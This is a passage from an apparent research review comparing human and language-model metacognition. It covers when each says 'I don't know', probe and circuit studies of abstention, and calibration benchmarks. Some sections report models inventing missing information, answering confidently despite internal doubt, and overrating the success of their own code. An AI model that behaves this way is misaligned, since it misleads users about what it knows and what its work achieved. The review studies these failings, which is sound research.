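Some of these scores are less impressive than they look, because about 69% of the Natural Questions test was unanswerable and a method that called every question unanswerable would have scored 82. The same method would have scored 67 on SQuAD and 57 on MuSiQue, so the probes' advantage is clearer on those tests. Probes that Slobodkin and colleagues trained on one test also worked on the others, though less well, so their accuracy did not come only from quirks of a single data set.

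The team tested whether the trace affected behaviour by removing it from a second model's activity as the model produced its first token. The model's F1 score for recognising unanswerable SQuAD questions fell from 50.1 to 31.2, which suggests it had been using the trace. The removal also reduced exact answers to answerable questions from 87.1% to 82.0%.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied how answering and declining compete in ten newer models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before a model writes anything, it computes a score for every possible first token. Nguyen and colleagues separated the tokens that begin a refusal, such as "Unsure", from all the others and calculated

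margin = highest score among answering tokens − highest score among declining tokens.

A positive margin favours answering. Its sign matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases. The margin also separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones.

Each part of the network adds its output to a running total, so the researchers could work out how much each part contributed to the margin. A small share of the parts, typically about 5%, accounted for most of the decision. Those that favoured answering tended to come earlier than those that favoured declining. Even on questions that the models correctly declined, contributions favoured answering through the first 80% of the layers, then shifted sharply towards declining. When a model answered a question it should have declined, this late shift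 was too weak to outweigh the earlier contributions.

This looks like the reverse of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refuses by default unless recognizing the subject suppresses the refusal. The difference may come from the models' training or from the questions. Two of Nguyen's three tests supplied passages full of relevant material, whereas the question about Michael Batkin supplied none.

Removing the parts of the models that promoted answering switched 31.7% of decisions from declining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. The account of an early push and a late correction also doesn't explain this result, since removing those parts should have made the models decline more. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that these parts also carry the information that distinguishes answerable from unanswerable questions, in which case "promoting answering" is too simple a description of what they do.

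A classifier trained on the activity of these few parts was 81% accurate at deciding whether to answer, 12 percentage points better than the margin. It also cut refusals of answerable questions from 32% to 13%. The networks evidently held more information about whether a question was answerable than their first tokens showed.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that models that reason at length decline unanswerable questions less often, even though a careful reader can find a missing premise by working through the question. The study tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that were unanswerable. In one of these, a user asks how much of a drug to give a dog but leaves out the dog's weight, which the prescription depends on. The main measure was the share of unanswerable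 questions on which a model declined, asked for clarification or pointed out the problem. Larger Llama models did hardly any better on this than smaller ones.

To isolate the effect of reasoning, the team compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models were 24% worse on average at recognising unanswerable questions. They did worse even in mathematics and science, where the team had made problems unanswerable by deleting the information before the final question. The reasoning models often made up the missing information and solved the resulting problem.

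The researchers also cut off the reasoning of one model, s1.1, at lengths between 512 and 4,096 tokens. Longer reasoning improved its accuracy on answerable problems, but on unanswerable ones the share of appropriate refusals stayed the same in one test and fell in another. A second open model showed the same trend, while OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

Models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), reasoning models likewise had internal information about whether a problem was solvable but failed to decline the unsolvable ones. At least part of the failure in these cases is therefore in how the models use this information when they respond. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training is responsible, because rewarding correct answers favours definite ones. In one series of models they tested,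 the rate of appropriate refusals fell after the training stage that used such rewards.

These results are mixed on whether models have anything like people's fast don't-know response. When the small models in Nguyen's study declined, their first-token scores usually favoured declining before they wrote anything. But they began their answers just as quickly, so they did not show the human pattern of declining faster than answering. Models that reason before responding are more fairly compared with people solving puzzles. People in Ackerman's study took longer to give up on problems than to answer them, so a long delay before "I don't know" would not in itself make a model unlike a person.

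A direct test would let models stop reasoning on their own and compare the number of tokens they write before declining with the number before answering. Kirichenko and colleagues imposed cut-offs, so their experiment measures the effect of extra reasoning, not when a model would stop without a cut-off.

### Whether advance confidence is about the model itself

A model might recognise hard questions without knowing anything specific about its own abilities. In the survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) note that researchers disagree about how to define metacognition in language models and whether models have it. Moran and Whiting (2026) use a demanding definition in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*. They require that a model be able to judge its own abilities without using them, and that its judgement reflect more than a sense of the question's difficulty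 that all models share.

One study tested 20 models from seven developers on six benchmarks covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. Before a model tried a question, the researchers asked it to say yes or no to whether it could answer, usually without some extra information they had withheld. On SQuAD, for example, they removed the passage and asked whether the model could answer without it.

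On the factual benchmarks, the replies largely fitted a single scale of difficulty. The order of difficulty was much the same across models, which differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they answered no. On SQuAD, this scale accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence, after the researchers adjusted for how readily each model answered yes. No single scale fitted the mathematics and programming benchmarks, but the statistical assumptions behind the method also failed there.

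Moran and Whiting then asked whether the more confident of two models was also the more successful one on the same question. This comparison can mislead. Suppose two models rank ten questions in the same order of difficulty. Model A says yes to the eight easiest and gets seven right, while model B says yes to the five easiest and gets four right. Only A says yes to questions 6, 7 and 8, and only A gets 6 and 7 right. The models differ in confidence because they apply different cut-offs to the same ranking, even though the difference seems to reflect what each model can do.

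The real correlations were tiny, at 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on one of the two mathematics benchmarks, and they disappeared when Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy. They also calculated how large the correlations would have been if each model had judged itself just as accurately but independently of the others. The calculated correlations were higher than the real ones, which suggests that nearly all of the models' accuracy in judging themselves came from what they shared.

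The other mathematics benchmark seemed to be an exception, with a correlation of 0.072 that remained among models of similar accuracy, but this came from pairs in which only one model did extended reasoning. When Moran and Whiting asked the reasoning models whether they could solve a problem, the models often solved it first and based their reply on the result. The resulting judgement is closer to retrospective confidence than to a feeling of knowing.

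Even the shared scale predicted difficulty poorly on questions where the models disagreed. On SQuAD, the correlation between how hard a question seemed to the models and how hard it proved to be was 0.59, but it fell to 0.23 when the researchers left out questions on which nearly all the models agreed.

Moran and Whiting also found a parallel to the 1986 study by Nelson and colleagues, in which average difficulty predicted people's recognition better than their own ratings did. They asked each model about each question 20 times and used the share of yes replies as its confidence. In six of seven comparisons, the average judgement of all the models predicted a model's success better than its own confidence did. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the AUROC was 0.75 for the average and 0.62 for its own judgement. The findings differ slightly because the human average came from people's actual results,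 while the models' average came from their predictions. As with people, the average can be the better predictor even if each model has some private information.

Comparing pairs of models is a better test of private information, and people seem to do better than models on a similar test. In the experiment by Jameson and colleagues, people predicted their own recognition more accurately than observers who had watched them try to answer. The models' yes or no replies showed almost no such advantage, though a graded rating might have revealed small differences that a single yes or no hid.

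There is some evidence that the models contain this information. In Brzezinka's experiment, the familiarity scores of two models helped predict their errors even after the analysis controlled for the popularity and type of each name. This is close to the test needed in light of the 1986 human result, though popularity is only a rough substitute for how other models would have done.

Moran and Whiting found a further sign in what the models wrote before saying yes or no. They trained a simple classifier on features of the question and of this text, such as its length and how often it contained words like "maybe" and "stuck". On three of the six benchmarks, the classifier was better than the model's own replies at predicting whether the model would be right. The largest gap was for a Gemini model on legal questions, where the classifier had an AUROC of 0.79 and the model's replies had 0.47,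 slightly worse than guessing.

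## Whether models judge themselves differently before and after answering

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, collected two kinds of judgement from language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Before answering a question, a model estimated P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. Given a finished answer, it estimated P(True), the probability that the answer is true.

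### P(IK) and P(True)

P(True) is the probability a model gives to "true" when it is shown its own answer and asked whether that answer is true. Measuring it needs no extra training, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated and typically close to 50% unless the prompt included worked examples. Models also judged an answer more accurately when the prompt showed several other answers they had given to the same question.

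A model has to be trained to estimate P(IK). Kadavath and colleagues added an output to the network that produces a single number instead of the next token. For each training question, they collected 30 answers from the model. If 20 were right, they labelled the question "I know" 20 times and "I don't know" 10 times. They then trained the whole network, including the new output, to predict these labels from the question alone.

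The table gives the AUROC of P(IK) for the largest model, after training on trivia only and after training on four kinds of question. Neither version was trained on the school mathematics problems.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia | Trained on four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Missing word in a story | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
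| School mathematics problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

What the model learned from trivia carried over unevenly to other subjects, where it was often poorly calibrated. P(IK) also changed sensibly with new information. For a question about which state set up a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a relevant Wikipedia article.

A high P(IK) does not always mean that the model knows something. If the task is to name a non-prime number between 1 and 100, a model that picks numbers at random will be right about three-quarters of the time. P(IK) might also measure only how hard a question is for everyone. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) for two models that had learned from different text, and looked at trivia questions that only one of them got right. The model that answered correctly had the higher average P(IK), but only by 5 to 7 percentage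 points. This fits Moran and Whiting's later finding that models' forecasts mostly reflect a shared sense of difficulty.

P(IK) and P(True) are not a fair before-and-after comparison, because P(IK) shows what training can extract from a question, while P(True) shows how a model responds to a prompt. The researchers also tried training models to state P(IK) in words, but early experiments did not show the large gains they had hoped for. Most of their models had no chat training, and they warned that chat-trained models would be less well calibrated.

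### What seeing the answer adds

A judgement about a finished answer can be more accurate than a forecast simply because the judge has seen the answer. Suppose a model answers easy questions correctly 80% of the time and hard ones 20% of the time, and a test contains equal numbers of each. The best possible forecast is 80% for every easy question and 20% for every hard one. Its AUROC is

0.8 × 0.8 + ½ × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.80.

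The first term is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer came from an easy question and a randomly chosen wrong one from a hard question. The rest gives half a point for ties. No forecast can score higher, because it is still uncertain which answer the model will produce. Someone who sees the answer could reach 1.0, so judgments made after answering could score up to 0.2 higher without a second process.

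Siedlecka and colleagues' anagram experiment suggested that people may also learn something from the act of answering. A language model has less to learn from it, because its activity depends only on the text so far. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* explains that a model reading an answer in its prompt ends up in exactly the same state as one that has just written the same answer in the same place. Kadavath and colleagues note that models usually have no explicit way to tell which words are their own. A model therefore judges its own answer much as it would judge someone else's.

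If a model makes good use of the extra information it has after an attempt, its later judgement should be at least as accurate as its forecast. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found weak evidence that the later judgement was less accurate. Three models attempted 100 difficult programming tasks. Before each attempt, another copy of the model read the task and the existing code and estimated the chance of success. Afterwards, a copy reviewed the finished change to the code. Neither copy could run the code. In another version of the experiment, the researchers told the later reviewer to look for bugs.

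| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate afterwards | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

All three models judged their chances of success slightly less accurately after seeing their solutions than before, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a model reviewing a solution becomes more confident when the solution looks plausible. In one task, a model had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Beforehand, it estimated a 45% chance of success because it might not know the exact name of an internal setting. After seeing the finished code, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the code failed. Telling the models to look for bugs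 seemed to help Claude and Gemini tell good solutions from bad ones, but it only made GPT less confident about all of them.

Confidence also changed while the models worked. Claude's average estimate of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three quarters of the way through. It fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed. The reviewers who later put success at 61% had seen the finished code but not the work that produced it.

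*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) found the opposite with agents that act in an environment. In all eight models, judgements after the task were more accurate than forecasts, though still generally too optimistic. The difference may depend on what the model can check. An agent that has moved an object may be able to see where it ended up, whereas Kaddour's reviewers had to judge whether code worked without running it.

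### Comparing many models

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, tested 20 models on 524 items each and concluded that judging an answer afterwards and deciding how to approach a question beforehand appear to be separable. The evidence depends heavily on how the battery measures each.

On five of the six tasks, the model picked an answer and then said whether it wanted to keep or withdraw it. The score was

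share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of right answers withdrawn.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average, at 39.4 percentage points. A model that keeps all its answers scores zero, even if it has some internal sign of which ones are wrong. Five models kept nearly all their answers, so their scores may reflect a tendency to keep answers rather than an inability to detect mistakes.

On the sixth task, the model chose how to proceed before answering. It could answer directly for a full point if right, take a hint for half a point, or decline for a quarter. Cacioli's measure was the share of questions the model answered directly. Across the 20 models, this share correlated at 0.17 with the withdrawal score. The 95% interval ran from −0.29 to 0.57, so the true relationship could be absent or fairly strong.

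The share of questions answered directly is also a poor measure of self-knowledge. A hint can earn at most half a point, so a model with a better than even chance of being right should always answer directly. At least one question was easy, asking for the chemical formula for water. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 98.6% of the questions directly and scored 0.91, so it was right about nine times in ten. Cacioli describes it as monitoring its answers without regulating its approach, but a model that is nearly always right has little reason to ask for hints.

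Even a precisely estimated correlation of zero across models would not show that any one model uses separate processes for the two judgements. Every model might base both on the same internal estimate, while developers had made some models bolder and others more cautious. A cautious model would ask for more hints but might be no better at recognising its mistakes afterwards. A positive correlation would not show that the judgements share a process either, since more capable models might do better on both measures even if the processes were separate.

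*The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 88 out of 100 on one test of confidence and 41 on another. Both tests ask for an answer and a confidence rating together, so the difference in scores does not show whether the model judges itself differently before and after answering. The higher score came from 24 questions with ratings from 1 to 10, and depended on how closely the ratings tracked correctness. The lower score came from 12 factual questions with ratings from 0 to 100. The model rated its confidence at 100 on eleven of them and 95 on the other, but the scoring program marked only eight answers right.

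The scoring widened this gap. Oliveira deducted up to 30 points from models that gave nearly the same rating every time, and chose the cut-offs for these deductions after seeing the data. Other reasonable cut-offs gave gaps between 30 and 56 points. The program also marked an answer about the 1998 Nobel Prize in Physics wrong because it included a winner's middle initial. By Oliveira's measure, the lower-scoring test had a reliability of 0.66, but the other four, including the higher-scoring one, were below 0.15. Gemini's identical ratings on the factual questions are a real weakness, but the 47-point figure means little.

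In *MetaLoop*, Petrova, Burden and Wynne tested whether models act on their uncertainty by giving seven tasks to 12 models and 460 people. Accurate models routinely approved their own errors, and accuracy did not predict metacognitive ability. Cacioli likewise found almost no correlation (0.16) between accuracy and the withdrawal score, though he describes the two rankings as largely inverted. Most models in *MetaLoop* gave usable confidence ratings but did not act on them appropriately, and only one combined good calibration with sensible bets. The *MIRROR* benchmark (2026) also reports a gap between what models register about their abilities and what they do. These gaps are between monitoring and control, and they can occur even if a model has only one way of monitoring itself.

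### Delegating a question and answering it again

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Christopher Ackerman, 2025; not the Ackerman who timed people giving up on puzzles) tests models through their choices instead of asking how confident they are. In its Delegate Game, a model sees how a teammate did on some earlier questions, then chooses whether to answer each new question or pass it to the teammate. Its goal is to maximise the number the team gets right. A model that knows what it knows should keep the questions it got right in an earlier test.

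After adjusting for surface signs of difficulty, such as a question's topic and length, Ackerman found only a weak correlation between a model's earlier correctness and its decision to answer. It never exceeded 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. For the models whose token probabilities were available, the spread of those probabilities across the options in the earlier test predicted the decisions better, with correlations of nearly 0.5 for the best model. Models may therefore use an internal signal that is a poor guide to correctness.

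They also relied on misleading cues. Several models passed more often on factual questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better player would have achieved alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the four sets. The models were no better at judging themselves on factual questions than on reasoning ones, whereas people seem to recognise their ignorance more easily when recalling a fact than when working something out.

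Ackerman's other test, the Second Chance Game, measures whether a model can predict what it would answer. He tells the model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing it that answer, and it has to give a different one. Because models sometimes change their answers anyway, he compared the results with a version in which he told the model that its earlier answer had been lost in transmission. The best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have. He could not explain the success of three OpenAI models by simpler strategies, such as guessing or choosing an implausible option.

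Different models did well at the two games, so Ackerman suggests that predicting an answer is a separate skill from judging whether one can answer, and a rarer one. He compares this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, when people know that they know it but cannot say it. But in both games the model judges without seeing its answer, so the results cannot show how judgements before and after answering differ. The differences between models could also come from their training. For example, OpenAI's models were generally reluctant to delegate, which would lower their scores in one game but not the other.

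### People and chatbots on the same tasks

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with people on several tasks, including trivia and a drawing game. In one study, 502 people, along with ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard, predicted the results of American football games. After predicting the week's games, they estimated how many of their predictions would be right.

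| | Correct predictions | Estimated correct | Average size of error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60.6% | 58.7% | 15.7 points |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 67.1% | 9.4 points |
| Bard | 56.7% | 65.7% | 11.2 points |

ChatGPT's errors were significantly smaller than people's, but its estimates hardly varied from week to week, with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points compared with 12.5 for its actual results. It was well calibrated because it kept giving a reasonable average. The games had not yet taken place, so the study could not show whether people or chatbots lower their confidence after learning that they did badly.

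Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* reports overconfidence in different chatbots over two years of testing, as newer versions replaced older ones. ChatGPT's football estimates are an exception.

Steyvers and Peters also conclude that people and models both tend to be overconfident, and that their confidence can distinguish right answers from wrong ones about equally well. They see a possible similarity in how confidence arises. Koriat has proposed that people feel sure when the candidate answers they generate agree with each other, and researchers can estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question repeatedly and measuring how much its answers agree.

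Confidence can come from different sources even when scores are similar. Steyvers and Peters note that models are worse than people at separating their own beliefs from those of a speaker. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* similarly found that asking three models to answer as an expert or as a layperson changed their stated confidence but not their accuracy. The models' confidence was also less sensitive to task difficulty than people's.

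Cash and colleagues argue that chatbots almost certainly cannot use the cues people get from the experience of answering, such as how easily an answer came to mind, because chatbots have no such feelings. But a model could use an internal trace of how well an answer fits the question without feeling anything, and researchers can look for such a trace in the model's activity.

### Disabling a judgement inside a model

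Some patients with brain damage have an inaccurate feeling of knowing but accurate retrospective confidence. To create the equivalent in a language model, researchers would find a pattern of activity that represents one judgement, remove it, and check whether the other judgement stays accurate. To show a double dissociation, they would need to do this in both directions, using the same model and questions.

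*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* comes close for the judgement after the answer. The researchers gave Gemma 3 27B a question, the answer it had previously produced and a request to rate its confidence. They then changed its activity at single positions in the text:

- **Erasing.** At the line break just after the answer, they replaced the activity with an average from 100 other questions. This partly disrupted the confidence rating. Doing the same one token later had no effect.
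- **Swapping.** They replaced the activity at the line break with activity from another question. If the other question had a low rating, confidence fell, and if it had a high one, confidence rose. The question and answer in the prompt stayed the same.
- **Blocking.** They stopped the position that produces the rating from drawing on the question and answer directly, which made little difference. Stopping it from drawing on the line break did disrupt the rating when the prompt was short.

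The model had apparently assessed the answer by the line break, before it reached the request for a rating. This counts against Steyvers and Peters's suggestion that models may not assess themselves unless prompted. The assessment was not especially accurate, though, as the stated ratings had an AUROC of 0.71, slightly below the 0.75 for the answer's token probabilities.

The researchers also changed the model's activity just before the answer, at the position from which it produces its first word, but this did not affect the confidence rating. Since the answer was already fixed in the prompt, this suggests that the rating does not draw directly on the model's state as it began to answer. That state could still affect confidence indirectly, by determining which answer the model gives.

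The model's internal activity before it answers does affect whether it declines. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave the same Gemma model multiple-choice questions with an extra option to decline. They changed the model's activity at the last position before the answer by adding a pattern that distinguished high-confidence questions from low-confidence ones. The model declined 28.2% of the questions without this change, 66.5% when its activity was shifted towards low confidence, and 7.0% when it was shifted towards high confidence.

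In these results, a change just before the answer affects declining but not confidence, while a change just after it affects confidence. Half of this apparent double dissociation is guaranteed by the design of the network, because a model's activity at one position cannot influence earlier positions. A change made after the answer could therefore never affect the earlier decision about whether to decline.

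The pattern that Kumaran and colleagues added may not be confidence in the ordinary sense, either. They built it by comparing questions on which the model strongly preferred answering to declining with questions on which the preference was weaker. Adding it could simply make the model more or less likely to decline. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from declining to answering. But they measured that shift from the probabilities of the options, which also determine the model's choice, so this explanation nearly restates the result.

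Another of their findings suggests that the two judgements overlap. They had four models rate their confidence in answers already given, then presented the same 1,000 questions again with the option to decline. The ratings helped predict which questions a model would decline, even after controlling for difficulty and the probability of the original answer. The ratings and the answer probabilities correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, so the ratings were not just a restatement of the probabilities. This analysis compares the judgements question by question within each model, whereas Cacioli's correlation compares them across models. Multiple-choice questions may exaggerate the overlap, however, because the model sees the possible answers before deciding whether to decline.

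A cleaner experiment would remove a signal that is present while the model reads the question. The features that Ferrando and colleagues found for known and unknown names are good candidates, because they affect refusals and appear at the name itself. Researchers could suppress them while keeping the answer fixed, then ask for a confidence rating. If the rating changed as well, familiarity would be influencing both judgements, as it did in Hanczakowski and colleagues' students. If only refusals changed, researchers could then look for a pattern that affects confidence in a finished answer but not forecasts.

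## How people and models decide to say "I don't know"

Whether someone says "I don't know" depends on how confident they are in their answer and how confident they need to be before giving it. If a quiz contestant and a witness under oath are both 60% sure of a name, the contestant will probably say it and the witness may not. Similarly, when Kumaran and colleagues changed Gemma's activity and it declined more questions, the change may have lowered its confidence or raised the confidence it needed to answer.

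### From an estimate to a decision

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, separate the estimate from the decision in a simple model:

1. The person searches memory for the best candidate answer.
2. Monitoring produces an estimate of the chance that this candidate is right.
3. The person compares the estimate with a criterion, the lowest chance they will accept. They set it according to what a right answer would gain them and a wrong one would cost.
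4. If the estimate reaches the criterion, they give the answer. Otherwise they withhold it.

The estimate is about a particular candidate answer, so it is closer to retrospective confidence than to a feeling of knowing. If nothing plausible comes to mind, as with the question about Thatcher's toothbrush, the model treats any candidate as a wild guess with no chance of being right.

When people can withhold answers, there are two ways to score their accuracy. Accuracy over all questions is the share of all questions they answer correctly, and accuracy over answered questions is the share of their answers that are correct. In Koriat and Goldsmith's example, five people were present at an event and a witness correctly names three of them. Her accuracy is 60% over the five people present and 100% over the names she gave. If she also names a fourth person who was not there, the first figure stays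 at 60% and the second falls to 75%.

A witness with a poor memory could score 100% on the second measure if she can tell which few details she has right and reports only those. A test that requires an answer to every question makes the two scores identical, so it cannot reveal this ability.

### How sure to be before answering

The best criterion follows from the rewards. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *k* points. If the chance of being right is *p*, then

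expected score from answering = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *k*.

Answering is better than declining when this is above 0, which means

*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*).

If a wrong answer loses 3 points, one should answer only if the chance of being right is above 0.75. With no penalty, the threshold is 0, so any guess that might be right is worth making.

To see how much the penalty matters, imagine someone who faces 100 questions and knows their exact chance of being right on each. That chance is 95% for 20 questions, 80% for another 20, and 60%, 30% and 10% for the remaining three groups of 20.

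| Penalty | Criterion | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 55 | 45 | 0 | 55% | 55% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 47 | 13 | 40 | 47% | 78% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 35 | 5 | 60 | 35% | 88% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 19 | 1 | 80 | 19% | 95% |

The person's self-knowledge is perfect in every row. But with no penalty, they give 45 wrong answers and never say "I don't know", just as someone with no self-knowledge would.

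As the criterion rises, the person also gives up more right answers for each wrong one avoided. Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 makes the person withhold 8 right answers and 32 wrong ones, while raising it from 3 to 10 makes them withhold another 16 right answers and only 4 more wrong ones. Koriat and Goldsmith found the same pattern in their simulations.

The rule is useful only if the estimates have some resolution. If someone gives every answer the same chance of being right, following the rule means answering everything or nothing, however good their calibration is.

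### Whether people follow the rule

Koriat and Goldsmith tested their model with 71 students and 60 general-knowledge questions. The students first had to answer every question and rate their confidence. They then took the same test with the option of leaving questions blank. Right answers earned one shekel, while wrong answers cost one shekel for some students and ten for others. The table shows the results for students who had to recall the answers instead of choosing from a list.

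| | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, answered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Had to answer everything | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Free to decline, penalty of 1 | 38.0% | 76.4% |
| Free to decline, penalty of 10 | 38.5% | 88.1% |

The students who faced the higher penalty happened to know more to begin with, so the penalty seemed to make students more accurate on the questions they answered without lowering their accuracy over all questions. After adjusting for this difference, and including the students who chose from a list, Koriat and Goldsmith found that the higher penalty reduced accuracy over all questions from 44.6% to 39.1%.

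Students' decisions about whether to answer closely followed their confidence. In the recall group, the average gamma correlation between confidence and the decision to answer was 0.97, compared with 0.87 between confidence and being right. Students relied on their confidence more than its accuracy justified, presumably because they had no better guide.

The researchers also worked out which criterion best reproduced each student's decisions. A single criterion per student accounted for 92% of them. It averaged 0.61 with the penalty of 1 and 0.84 with the penalty of 10, while the best criteria would have been 0.50 and 0.91, so the students adjusted in the right direction but not far enough. The experimenters had promised that nobody would have to pay for losses, so a student who expected to end up below zero had little reason to fear another penalty. This may explain why the average criterion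 stayed below 0.91.

A sensible criterion for when to answer cannot make up for a bad estimate of whether the answer is right. In a second experiment, 30 students answered a mixture of ordinary questions and deceptive ones, such as who composed the "Unfinished Symphony", which many people confidently attribute to Mozart or Beethoven instead of Schubert. The students used similar criteria for both kinds, averaging 0.68 for the ordinary questions and 0.63 for the deceptive ones. Being free to decline raised their accuracy from 27.9% to 75.0% on the ordinary questions, but only from 11.8% to 21.0% on the deceptive ones, well below the 50% they needed to break even with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

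The deceptive questions were also harder, so Koriat and Goldsmith put together non-deceptive questions that were about equally hard. On these, accuracy rose from 11.2% to 63.0%. The students' problem with the deceptive questions was therefore misleading confidence. Familiar cues caused a milder version of this problem for the students in Hanczakowski and colleagues' study.

### When people give up

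Koriat and Goldsmith's model describes what people do with a candidate answer, but not how long they look for a better one. Ackerman adds time, proposing that people think about a question until one of three stopping rules applies:

- Their confidence is high enough to submit an answer. On many tasks, the level they require falls as time passes.
- Their confidence is so low that they opt out. This level stays the same however long they have been thinking.
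- They reach a time limit and submit the best answer they have.

She tested this in three experiments with 596 people, one of them a reanalysis of earlier data. Two used word analogies, such as "Chick is to hen as calf is to what?", and the third used general-knowledge questions with numerical answers. Everyone chose an answer and rated their confidence. Most then decided whether to submit the answer or opt out, while control groups had to submit every answer. In most groups, a right answer earned 2 points or pence and a wrong one lost 2.

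Average confidence in the answers people withheld was between about 30% and 40% when the scale started at 0%, and between 42% and 47% when it started at 25%, the chance of guessing right. It was similar for people who could click "I don't know" and people who could click "Better skip it". The two groups also withheld answers about equally often, so having to admit ignorance apparently did not discourage people from opting out.

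Confidence in withheld answers was also unrelated to how long people had spent on them. The average correlation was between −0.11 and 0.10 in every group. For submitted analogies, the average correlation was between −0.29 and −0.46, because people accepted lower confidence the longer they thought.

These results support a constant opt-out level, but less strongly than they might seem to. Many people opted out only a few times, so their individual correlations were very noisy. People also had to choose an answer before they could withhold it, so the experiments gave no direct evidence of anyone giving up in the middle of a search. In a pilot study of 126 people, removing the requirement to answer first made no significant difference to how often they opted out.

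The 30% to 40% figure is the average confidence of all the answers that fell below the criterion, so it has to be lower than the criterion itself. An average of 35% is compatible with a criterion of 50%, which is the best one when gains and losses are equal. The average can also stay nearly constant while the criterion moves. In one group, people started with a bonus of 60 pence, lost 4 pence for each wrong answer they submitted, and gained nothing for right ones. They opted out of 23.1% of the questions, compared with 12.0% in the group with equal gains and losses, but their average confidence in withheld answers was only slightly higher (46.8% compared with 42.8%). Since they opted out nearly twice as often, they had probably raised their criterion, as Koriat and Goldsmith's students did.

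That group also provides the clearest evidence that people opt out too rarely. Since they could only lose money by answering, the best policy was to opt out of every question immediately. Only one of the 63 people did so, and 12 never opted out. Their confidence cannot explain this, because under these rules even a 99% chance of being right did not make answering worthwhile. But Ackerman suggests that they may have answered because they wanted to succeed at the task, or to protect their reputation on the website that had recruited them.

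When gains and losses were equal, overconfidence was part of the problem. In the second experiment, people were on average 82% confident in the answers they submitted to analogy problems, and 74% of those answers were right. On a set of misleading logic and mathematics problems from Ackerman's earlier work, people opted out of only 7%, although 35% of the answers they submitted were right. As with the deceptive questions, they tended to feel sure of their wrong answers.

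The option to say "I don't know" can help even when people underuse it. On the general-knowledge questions, people who had the option finished with an average of 10.8 pence, while those who had to submit every answer finished with −5.8 pence.

### "Don't know" and "don't remember"

People who decline a question can also indicate why they can't answer it. Umanath, Coane and colleagues (2023), in *Ecological validity of don't remember and don't know*, asked 148 younger and older adults about 87 news events from 2006 to 2016. Participants rated each event's familiarity from 1 to 5, then tried to answer a question about it, such as how Saddam Hussein was executed. They could type "I don't know" or "I don't remember", and the researchers did not tell them how the two differed. Participants later answered the same questions with four options to choose from.

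| First response | Familiarity of the event | Right on the later test |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 3.66 | 94% |
| "I don't remember" | 3.16 | 62% |
| Wrong answer | 3.19 | 43% |
| "I don't know" | 1.84 | 42% |

Participants were much better at recognising the correct answer after saying "I don't remember" than after saying "I don't know". When the researchers asked what the phrases had meant, 88% of the explanations of "I don't know" included the word "never", typically to say that the person had never learned the fact, while none of the explanations of "I don't remember" did. A listener could use this difference to decide whether to give a hint.

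When participants answered wrongly, they were as familiar with the event as when they said "I don't remember", but they recognised the right answer no more often than after saying "I don't know". Familiarity with an event may have encouraged people to answer questions about details they had never learned.

"I don't know" is still ambiguous. Umanath and colleagues describe an experiment in which some questions were about details that were not in the study material. People said "I don't know" more often to these unanswerable questions than to answerable ones. But when they explained what they meant, they more often said that they had missed the detail than that it had never been there.

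### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply the same reasoning about penalties to language models. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The differing dates suggest that the model had little basis for any of them, but it did not decline to answer.

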